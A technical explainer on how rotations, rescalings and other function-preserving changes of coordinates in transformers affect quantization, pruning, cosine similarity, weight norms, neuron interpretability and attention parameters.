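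The best rotation differs from block to block, but the residual stream carries vectors from one block to the next. SliceGPT therefore adds a matrix to the residual connection to convert one block's coordinates into the next one's. The network still computes the same function before anything is deleted, but the extra matrix adds some computation.

Even in the best coordinates for this purpose, small activations can be important. Thrash and colleagues disturbed the stream by equal amounts in different directions and found different effects on the output. They then chose which directions to delete based on both activation size and the output's sensitivity to each direction. When they deleted 30% of the coordinates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, its perplexity was 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the intact model.

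### Removing outliers

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, and the largest value in a vector usually sets the spacing between them. This works poorly for large language models because a few coordinates of the residual stream can be up to 20 times larger than any other.

Suppose a format stores each entry of a vector as a whole number from −7 to 7 times a spacing, which is one-seventh of the largest entry. For the vector (7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the spacing is 1, so the format stores (7, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.48. The 4×4 matrix from the earlier example rotates the original vector to (4.1, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3). The spacing is now 0.586, so the format stores about (4.1, 3.51, 3.51, 3.51), and the squared error falls to 0.14.

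*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) did this to the Llama-2 models. It folded the gains into the weights, then rotated the stream with a large matrix of the same kind (a Hadamard matrix) with randomly chosen signs. It also inserted a few more rotations inside the blocks, each cancelled by its inverse in the next weights. These changes left the outputs the same apart from rounding error, and the outliers disappeared in the activations plotted in the paper. *QuaRot* then quantized the model. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks.

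| Version | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 70B perplexity | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 5.47 | 69.8% | 3.32 | 77.1% |
| Rotated, 8-bit, simple rounding | 5.50 | 69.7% | 3.33 | 77.2% |
| Rotated, 4-bit, simple rounding | 8.37 | 58.3% | 4.14 | 73.6% |
| Rotated, 4-bit, GPTQ for the weights | 6.10 | 65.6% | 3.79 | 76.0% |

GPTQ is a more careful way of rounding weights. All the rotated versions are rotated the same way, so the large differences between them come from the rounding. At 8 bits, the models lose almost nothing. At 4 bits, the 7B model loses 11.6 percentage points of accuracy with simple rounding and 4.2 with GPTQ. With SmoothQuant, an older method that rescales coordinates instead of rotating them, the 7B model had a perplexity of 83.1 under 4-bit simple rounding.

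Elhage and colleagues checked the exact step separately by applying random rotations to the weights of a trained 200-million-parameter model, without quantizing it. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

Later methods look for better rotations than a random one. Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (2026), in *ConQuR*, start from the fact that rotation cannot change a vector's length. It can only reduce the largest coordinate, which limits the rounding error, and that coordinate is smallest when all coordinates are equal in size. They measure evenness with the participation ratio,

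(Σyᵢ²)² / (d·Σyᵢ⁴),

which is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and 1/d when only one is nonzero. In Llama-2 7B, most activations scored close to 0 before rotation and about 0.3 after a Hadamard rotation. With the learned rotation, some scored above 0.6.

The choice of rotation can make a large difference to accuracy after rounding. Thrash and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3 70B, with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 57.5% with QuaRot, 65.4% with SpinQuant, which trains its rotations, and 68.2% with one version of ConQuR. The unquantized model scored 72.7%. On Llama-2 7B, all the methods were within half a percentage point of each other. Before quantization, none of these rotations changes the model's function, so comparing outputs at full precision would not reveal how well the model will survive rounding with each one.

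### Sparsity depends on the axes

Rotation can also concentrate activations in fewer coordinates. *LaRoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to skip computation by keeping only the largest coordinates of the vector entering a block, for each token, and setting the rest to zero. The paper tests this in the original coordinates, with one rotation for the whole model, and with a separate rotation for each layer. The rotations follow the principal components of the activations. The table gives perplexities for Llama-3 8B, which has a perplexity of 6.13 when it keeps every coordinate.

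| Coordinates | 25% set to zero | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.29 | 7.71 | 9.39 |
| One rotation for the model | 6.35 | 7.76 | 9.43 |
| One rotation per layer | 6.23 | 7.22 | 8.57 |

The share of zeros is the same within each column, but the damage depends on the coordinates. A single rotation was slightly worse than none, so rotation helps only when it suits the layer. The separate rotations need extra matrices between layers, which add about 6% to the computation.

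QuaRot rotates the hidden space to spread activations evenly over the coordinates, while LaRoSA rotates it to make them uneven so that it can drop more of them. Under most rotations, even exact zeros in a stream vector become nonzero. Anyone who claims that "half of this layer's activations are close to zero" therefore needs to specify the coordinates.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether two activations have related meanings. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Writing the vectors as columns now, replace u by Du and v by Dv. Their dot product changes from uᵀv to

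(Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv.

The lengths change in the same way, and with G = DᵀD the new cosine is

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv).

If D is a rotation, G = I and the cosine stays the same. Other invertible matrices can change it drastically. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If D triples the first coordinate, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. If D triples the second coordinate instead, the cosine is −0.8. In both cases, the output stays the same if the linear readout divides the tripled coordinate by 3.

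*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested this on two small image classifiers by multiplying a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by the matrix's inverse. All the predictions stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by an average of 0.133 for the Digits dataset of handwritten numerals and 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

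Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbors before and after the change, dividing the number of neighbors in both sets by the number in either set. This overlap score was 0.72 on both datasets, which means the two sets shared about 8.4 neighbors, so about 16% of the neighbors changed. Cain overstates the change as about 28%, which is how far the score falls below a perfect match.

The effect grows with the condition number of D, the ratio between the most and the least that D stretches any direction. At a condition number of 1, D is a rotation, and the cosines on CIFAR-10 stayed the same. At 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, and the nearest neighbor changed in about 37% of cases. These networks were small, and Cain changed only one layer, the one directly before a linear classifier. In a transformer with RMSNorm, the normalization rules out most of the matrices that would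 change the cosines between stream vectors. But the cosines between the normalized vectors that enter a block can still change without changing the function, because folding unequal gains into the next weights stretches the coordinates of those vectors by different amounts.

Learned embeddings have the same problem when a model uses only their dot products. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict a person's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. If the person's vector is (1, 2) and the item's is (4, 3), the score is 10. Doubling the first coordinate of every item and halving that of every person keeps the score at 10 but changes the cosines between items. The paper shows that these cosines can be arbitrary even when the dot products have a single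 correct value.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this result but attributes the ambiguity to the training objective. If training keeps every embedding at unit length, the ambiguity disappears, because a matrix that stretched some directions more than others would break that constraint. Normalizing the vectors only after training on dot products does not help, because cosine similarity already divides by their lengths. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 both before and after normalizing.

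### Why trained networks favor some axes

In real models, some coordinates of the stream stand out. In the 200-million-parameter model of Elhage and colleagues, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point during a test. If all rotations of the stream give the same function, one might expect training to settle on an arbitrary one. Each feature would then be spread over all d coordinates, adding about 1/√d of its size to each, and no coordinate would stand out.

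They also used a more general measure, kurtosis. For coordinates with a mean near zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few coordinates dominate. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. This fits the ConQuR measurements, because when the mean is near zero, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the kurtosis, so a kurtosis of 3 corresponds to a ratio of 0.33.

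Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the setup at a time:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The outliers remained, so LayerNorm was not responsible.
- They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. It performed as well as the original. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for their calculations.
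- They gave every read and write its own rotation. Performance was again the same, and only slight traces of outliers remained.

Models evidently do not need special axes in the stream to work well. The experiments are also strong evidence that limited numerical precision is not the cause of such axes. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer that trains most transformers. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent does not have this dependence, because rotating the weights also rotates the gradient, which makes every step the rotated version of the original step.

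Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees and reflecting it gives (2.83, 1.41), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). Undoing both turns that step into (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up to the work of Elhage and colleagues, makes the same comparison for whole training runs. Rotating the weights, training, and rotating back gives the same model with plain gradient descent but a different one with Adam. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because another, unidentified mechanism could also be at work.

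Inside an MLP there is a stronger reason for particular axes to matter, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) in the same way as above gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so this rotation of the hidden layer does not preserve the network's function, though permutations and positive rescalings still do. As long as the neurons keep their order, "neuron 7 is active" is therefore a more stable statement about a ReLU hidden layer than "coordinate 7 is large" is about the residual stream.

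Because of these preferences, ordinary training reaches only some parts of the orbit. Two models trained in the same way with the same optimizer may both have a few dominant coordinates, and comparing their outliers or sparsity can then be informative. The comparison fails if someone has rotated one of the models for compression, even though its full-precision outputs have not changed.

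## Normalization layers

RMSNorm permits rotations and also removes a vector's overall size. In a pre-norm transformer, every block reads the residual stream through a normalization layer, so scaling the whole stream up or down by a factor of ten doesn't change the output.

### The free size of the residual stream

Choose a positive number c and multiply by c everything that writes to the stream, including any output biases. Leave the matrices that read from the stream as they are. With n(x) again standing for x divided by its root mean square, the computation runs as follows:

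1. The stream starts at cx instead of x.
2. Normalization gives n(cx) = n(x), because the root mean square also grows by a factor of c.
3. The block receives the same input as before, so its hidden activations are the same, and it writes cF(x) instead of F(x).
4. The new stream is cx + cF(x) = c(x + F(x)).
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for every block, and the final normalization removes c before the last matrix scores the next token.

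LayerNorm works the same way, since the mean it subtracts also grows by a factor of c. Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them. In these models, keeping the outputs the same also requires dividing the final normalization layer's gains and biases by c.

If a stream is (3, 4, 0, 0) and a block adds (0, −4, 0, 4), the result is (3, 0, 0, 4). Both stream vectors have a root mean square of 2.5, so they normalize to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) and (1.2, 0, 0, 1.6). Scaling the stream and the block's output by c = 10 changes the stream vectors to (30, 40, 0, 0) and (30, 0, 0, 40) and their root mean square to 25, but the normalized vectors stay the same.

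| Measurement | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of either stream vector | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Squared distance between the two | 0.32 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Projection of the second on the fourth axis | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Activation norms, squared distances and unnormalized projections can therefore change while the outputs stay the same, and so can the result of any penalty or threshold based on them. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose reading a feature by projecting the hidden state onto a direction of unit length. They count the feature as present if the projection is above a threshold, and use the size of the projection to measure the feature's strength. In the example, a threshold of 2 detects the feature at c = 1 and misses it at c = 0.1, although the network computes the same function.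 Fixing the length of the direction does not prevent this, because the arbitrary scale is in the hidden state.

Comparisons within one network are safer because the same factor c applies to all layers and tokens. If the residual stream is three times as long at layer 20 as at layer 5, it still is after rescaling, and any ranking of tokens by their projections also stays the same.

The factor has to apply to everything that is added to the stream. If only the embedding grows tenfold in the example, the block adds (0, −4, 0, 4) to (30, 40, 0, 0), and the normalized result is (1.28, 1.53, 0, 0.17) instead of (1.2, 0, 0, 1.6). *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in small transformers trained to classify 3D point clouds, where the class should stay the same when a cloud grows or shrinks. Models without residual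 connections learned this easily, and their only remaining error came from the bias in the input layer. In full transformers, the residual stream carried the input's size forward. The trained models compensated by producing attention outputs much longer than the stream vectors they were added to.

The algebra is not quite exact, because normalization layers add a constant ε to the mean square before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying the stream by c then has the same effect as dividing ε by c². With ε = 0.00001, the first coordinate of the normalized (3, 4, 0, 0) is 1.200 at c = 1, 1.190 at c = 0.01 and 0.744 at c = 0.001. Growing the stream brings the result closer to normalization without ε, while shrinking it changes the output noticeably once the mean square gets close to ε. Multiplying ε by c² as well keeps the output exactly the same.

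### Weights that feed a normalization layer

A single weight matrix can also be rescaled by any positive factor without changing the network's outputs if a normalization layer directly follows it. Batch normalization, common in image networks, subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of training examples and divides the result by the neuron's standard deviation. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by w, and the inputs in the batch are 1, 2 and 3. The neuron computes w, 2w and 3w, which batch normalization converts to −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for every positive w.

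LayerNorm standardizes across the neurons of a layer, so rescaling the weight matrix before it leaves the outputs unchanged only if one scales the whole matrix by the same factor, as van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. In current language models, the clearest case is the matrices that compute queries and keys, in models that normalize both. One can also multiply a matrix that comes after a normalization layer by c and divide the layer's gains by c without changing the outputs.

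For these weights, a penalty on the squared norm cannot favor one function over another, because for any function the penalty can fall arbitrarily close to zero while the function stays the same. By contrast, the ReLU neuron at the start had an orbit minimum of 12, set by its function. Van Laarhoven concluded that the penalty has no regularizing effect of its own on such weights.

### Why weight decay still matters there

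Developers nevertheless use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and it helps normalized networks by changing how fast they learn. If the loss depends only on the direction of a weight vector w, multiplying the length of w by α divides its gradient by α, as in a rescaled ReLU network. A step of a given length also turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. Suppose the gradient has size 1 when w has length 1, and the learning rate η is 0.1. In the Adam column, the optimizer takes steps of length 0.1 whatever the size of the gradient.

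| Length of w | Gradient | Turn per step, plain gradient descent | Turn per step, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.057° | 0.57° |

Van Laarhoven summarized this as an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for Adam. Weight decay shortens w and so speeds up learning, even though the penalty is meant to restrain the network. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) proves an exact law for Adam's effective step size when ε, the small constant in Adam's own denominator, is zero. It also shows that for larger ε, the deviation from this law grows with the length of the weights.

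Without weight decay, the effective learning rate falls during training. The loss does not change along w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, every step of plain gradient descent then lengthens w:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured this kind of growth in 104 checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The length of its weight vector grew as the square root of the number of training steps, the rate they derived for steps perpendicular to the weights under T5's learning rate schedule. The cosine between the steps and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly zero. The near-zero cosine fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since random steps in so many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular to the weights.

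In Van Laarhoven's tests of a small batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10, combinations of learning rate and weight decay with the same effective learning rate gave about the same test error. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the strength of the weight decay barely mattered, except at very high settings. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without weight decay the effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data. The effective learning rate accounted for nearly all of the improvement in generalization from weight decay in batch-normalized networks.

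The same mechanism operates in language models, which mostly train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay, and adds an update of length ηU. Adam keeps U roughly constant. If the updates are perpendicular to the weights, the length settles where growth and shrinkage balance:

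‖w‖² ≈ ηU²/(2λ).

The length is then proportional to √(η/λ), and the relative step size, ηU/‖w‖, is proportional to √(ηλ). *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) gives the same proportions and describes weight decay as a second learning rate setting.

According to these formulas, doubling η and halving λ should double the length of the weights and leave learning unchanged. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trained a language model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, and again with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The two loss curves nearly coincided, and the query and key matrices in the plotted layer had about twice the norm in the second run. The two models don't compute exactly the same function, since they come from separate training runs, but comparing their weight norms would show a factor of two that came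 from the choice of η and λ.

Weight norms also change during a single run for the same reason. When training a model with 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues saw the norms of the query, key and value matrices rise and fall with the learning rate. Gradient norms increased late in training as the weights shrank, as expected from the 1/α rule, so a rising gradient norm at that stage doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

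Wen and colleagues note that many matrices in language models are only approximately scale-invariant, so the theory is approximate for them, but it is still accurate enough to be useful. Their optimizer, Hyperball, fixes the norm of each attention and MLP matrix at its initial value and sets the relative step size directly, with no weight decay. Combined with the optimizer Muon, it reached losses that AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more training data to match. With ordinary weight decay, Muon's advantage over AdamW was about 10%. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) likewise finds that the best effective learning rate extrapolates to long training runs more reliably than the best nominal one.

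Applying weight decay to scale-invariant weights does not limit which functions the network can compute, but it affects which one training finds. The final norm of these weights is therefore a poor measure of how complex the learned function is.

### Softmax linear units

The rescalings discussed so far apply one common factor to a whole stream or matrix, but a normalization layer inside a block rescales each activation vector separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) encountered the consequences of this when they tried to design a network whose neurons are easier to interpret.

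Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. Elhage and colleagues looked for an activation function that would discourage this spreading. They replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU,

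SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where softmax turns the vector x into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger entries. Each neuron's value is then multiplied by its share. A neuron that stands out keeps most of its value, while a pattern spread evenly over many neurons shrinks.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With a LayerNorm added directly after SoLU, models ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

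The researchers came to suspect that the LayerNorm helped partly by undoing SoLU's intended effect. For example, in a layer of eight neurons, two inputs to SoLU can have the same magnitude even though one has a single neuron at 4 and the rest at 0, while the other has four neurons at 2 and the rest at 0.

| | One neuron at 4 | Four neurons at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.44 |
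| Length after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.88 |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2.83 | 2.83 |

SoLU makes the spread-out pattern four times shorter than the concentrated one, but LayerNorm restores it to equal length, so later layers get it at full strength. Anyone who looks at the activations before the LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, sees four barely active neurons.

Part of SoLU's suppression has no effect on the function at all. Softmax divides every entry by the same total, and LayerNorm ignores a common factor, so

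LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

Leaving out the division would give a network with the same outputs, but the four small activations in the example would be 14.8 instead of 0.44. The LayerNorm does preserve the contrast between neurons in the same vector. If one neuron has the value 4 and another 2, their ratio goes from 2 to about 15. A concentrated feature can therefore suppress a spread-out one when both are present, and the spread-out one has a large effect mainly when nothing else is active.

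To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes on the texts that activated it most. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Models | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
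|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. The gain in the 64-layer model could be due to chance, which typically produces a difference of about 9 percentage points with 60 neurons per group. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard 16-layer model and the one with SoLU, so SoLU was not the only cause of the improvement.

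This test covered only strong activations, and the results differed for weak ones. One researcher sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. Weak activations came from unrelated text much more often after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the pattern is what one would expect if LayerNorm amplifies features that SoLU had kept small.

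Elhage and colleagues called SoLU a "double-edged sword" because it made some features easy to read but probably made others harder to find. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen everything. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they could understand features in early layers where they had previously made almost no progress. Performance recovered when they added LayerNorm, which they took as moderate evidence for superposition. In a note added later, they were more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have a single meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. This becomes a bigger problem in models designed to make the strong activations clean.

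### Neurons that act through the normalization scale

Rescaling the whole residual stream leaves the output unchanged, but changing the relative sizes of its parts can change it. If a block adds a long vector to the stream, normalization shrinks everything else in it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that affect the output almost entirely through this shrinking.

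Suppose the final stream is (3, 0, 0, 0), and the output matrix scores token A by the first normalized coordinate and token B by the second. The normalized stream is (2, 0, 0, 0), so the scores are 2 and 0, and A has a probability of 88%. Now a neuron in the last layer adds 4 to the fourth coordinate, which the output matrix ignores. The stream becomes (3, 0, 0, 4), which normalizes to (1.2, 0, 0, 1.6). The scores are now 1.2 and 0, so A is still the most likely token, but its probability drops to 77%.

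Direct logit attribution, a common way to measure a neuron's effect, multiplies the neuron's output vector by the output matrix to see which scores (logits) it raises. For this neuron the result is zero because the output matrix gives the fourth coordinate zero weight. The coordinate still affects the logits because it contributes to the length by which normalization divides. Changing an activation along a direction that every later matrix maps to zero can therefore still change the outputs, which would not happen in a network without normalization.

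In real models, the output matrix can almost erase some directions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, it does this to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues noticed last-layer neurons that had unusually large output weights but hardly affected the scores directly. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the researchers reasoned that these neurons had to be useful for something. They found that the neurons write almost exclusively to the nearly erased directions.

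To test the explanation, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this while holding the LayerNorm denominator at its original value, which blocks any effect that runs through the scale. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed about 80% of the effect for these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2.

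The effect on confidence can be large. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice in a row, which lets the model predict the second half with high confidence. During the repeat, they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible tokens, fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on repeated phrases in ordinary web text. The neuron works as a hedge that slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

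*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later compared GPT-2 Medium with a version that has no LayerNorm. Disabling the three strongest of these neurons in the original lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, disabling them changed neither. Together with the frozen-denominator test, this is strong evidence that the neurons act through the normalization scale.

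A direct reading misses more in some models than in others. In the Pythia and Gemma models that Stolfo and colleagues examined, only 30% to 40% of the entropy neurons' effect came through the scale, and they could not explain why. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off activations, may be one factor. When they compared two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had more directions that its output matrix maps to nearly zero.

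## Attention: queries, keys, temperature and values

In the residual stream, normalization rules out almost every change of coordinates except rotation. An attention head usually has no normalization between its query and key matrices, or between its value and output matrices, so any invertible matrix can change the coordinates in either place without changing the head's output.

### Two free matrices in every head

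A head reads the normalized stream vector xᵢ at each position and computes a query qᵢ = xᵢW_Q, a key kᵢ = xᵢW_K and a value vᵢ = xᵢW_V. These are row vectors with d_h coordinates each, 64 in GPT-2. The attention score of position i for position j, also called a logit, is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢkⱼᵀ/√d_h.

Softmax turns the scores of position i into its attention pattern, a set of positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values vⱼ, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, and writes the result, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼW_O, to the stream.

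Take any invertible matrix A, and replace W_Q by W_QA and W_K by W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ. Every score stays the same, because

(qᵢA)(kⱼ(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = qᵢAA⁻¹kⱼᵀ = qᵢkⱼᵀ.

If the queries and keys have biases, these must be multiplied by the same two matrices, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains. The values can be transformed separately. For any invertible matrix B, replacing W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹W_O leaves vⱼW_O unchanged.

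The example below compares one query with two keys and leaves out the division by √d_h. The second column uses an A that stretches the query's first coordinate tenfold, and the third uses one that mixes the two coordinates.

| | Original | Stretched | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (20, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Keys | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Query length | 2.24 | 20.02 | 1.41 |
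| Key lengths | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 1.41 and 1 |
| Cosine between the keys | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Scores | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

Unlike rescaling the residual stream, applying the matrix A can change which of two vectors is longer. Whether a head gives the first token a longer key than the second therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even when both keys come from the same input.

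The products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O do not depend on A or B. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) propose building attention directly from these products. They multiply the queries and keys by the same matrix, so they allow only rotations. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues instead multiply the keys by the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to the queries, which allows any invertible matrix.

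### Counting the freedom

A layer with h heads has h independent choices of A and h of B, and the heads can also be reordered. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that, for all but exceptional weight settings, a standard attention layer has no other symmetries. The version in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) requires each head's four matrices to have full rank and no two heads to have the same product W_QW_Kᵀ. These conditions are easy to meet. Both theorems cover attention without biases. A key bias adds one more freedom, described below.

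An invertible 64 × 64 matrix has 64² = 4,096 free entries. A model with 12 layers of 12 such heads, a common shape at about 110 million parameters, therefore has

2 × 12 × 12 × 4,096 = 1,179,648

independent directions in which its weights can move without any change in the function. This agrees with the figure of over 1.1 million that Wang and Wang report for a 110-million-parameter model, and is about 1% of its parameters. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) has the same term in its own count and adds the rotations of the residual stream, which contribute another 293,761 directions for a stream of 768 coordinates.

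Wang and Wang also applied such changes to pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The outputs stayed the same to machine precision, while transformations outside the group caused large errors.

### Designs that leave less freedom

Most current language models modify attention in ways that shrink this group. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between positions m and n then depends on their distance through a rotation R between the two matrices, and the change of coordinates turns W_QRW_Kᵀ into

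W_QARA⁻¹W_Kᵀ.

A and A⁻¹ cancel only if AR = RA. In the example above, suppose the two coordinates form one pair and the first key's distance from the query corresponds to a quarter turn. The original query (2, 1) becomes (1, −2), and its score with the key (1, 0) is 1. The stretched query (20, 1) becomes (1, −20), and its score with (0.1, 0) is 0.1, so stretching has changed the function.

Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE leaves only one rotation and one scale factor free for each pair of coordinates. Each head therefore has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the same reduction from d² to d. The freedom between values and output is unchanged, because RoPE does not act on the values. Older encodings that add a position vector to the input preserve the whole group of query-key transformations.

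With RoPE, the angle between two keys and the ratio of their lengths are meaningful within one pair of coordinates, because they no longer depend on the choice of A. Over the whole key they still depend on A, because each pair has its own scale factor.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove that each group then has a single A and a single B, again apart from exceptional weights. If one head's queries are halved, the shared keys must double to keep that head's scores the same. This also doubles the scores of every other head in the group unless their queries are halved too.

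Query-key normalization divides each query and each key by its own root mean square before the dot product, which makes each score a cosine similarity up to a fixed factor. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced the idea. Large models use it because queries and keys can otherwise grow during training until the scores become unstable. The normalization rules out stretching and mixing for the same reason that RMSNorm does in the residual stream, so A must be a rotation or reflection. But it also lets W_Q and W_K each be multiplied by any positive number without changing the scores, as with any matrix that feeds a normalization layer.

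The table applies these rules to the model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

| Attention | Query-key directions | Value-output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 589,824 | 589,824 |
| RoPE | 9,216 | 589,824 |
| Four groups of three query heads | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| Query-key normalization, no gains | 290,592 | 589,824 |

In practice, query-key normalization usually comes with learned gains, which *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) writes as coordinate-by-coordinate factors γ_q and γ_k. In the residual stream, the next weight matrix can absorb unequal gains, but here the dot product comes next, so there is no matrix to absorb them. If the products of the two gains differ in size from coordinate to coordinate, then of the rotations that preserve the attention scores, only sign flips and reorderings of the coordinates remain. The gains also add a small freedom, because doubling an entry of γ_q and halving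 the same entry of γ_k leaves the scores unchanged. With RoPE, both coordinates of a pair must share the factor.

The effect of rescaling a query matrix also depends on how many coordinates the normalization covers. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a headwise version, with one root mean square per head, from a layerwise version, with one for all heads. Suppose the queries of two heads both have a root mean square of 1. Doubling the first head's query matrix has no effect in the headwise version. In the layerwise version, the common root mean square rises from 1 to 1.58, so the first head's scores grow by 26% and the second head's shrink by 37%.

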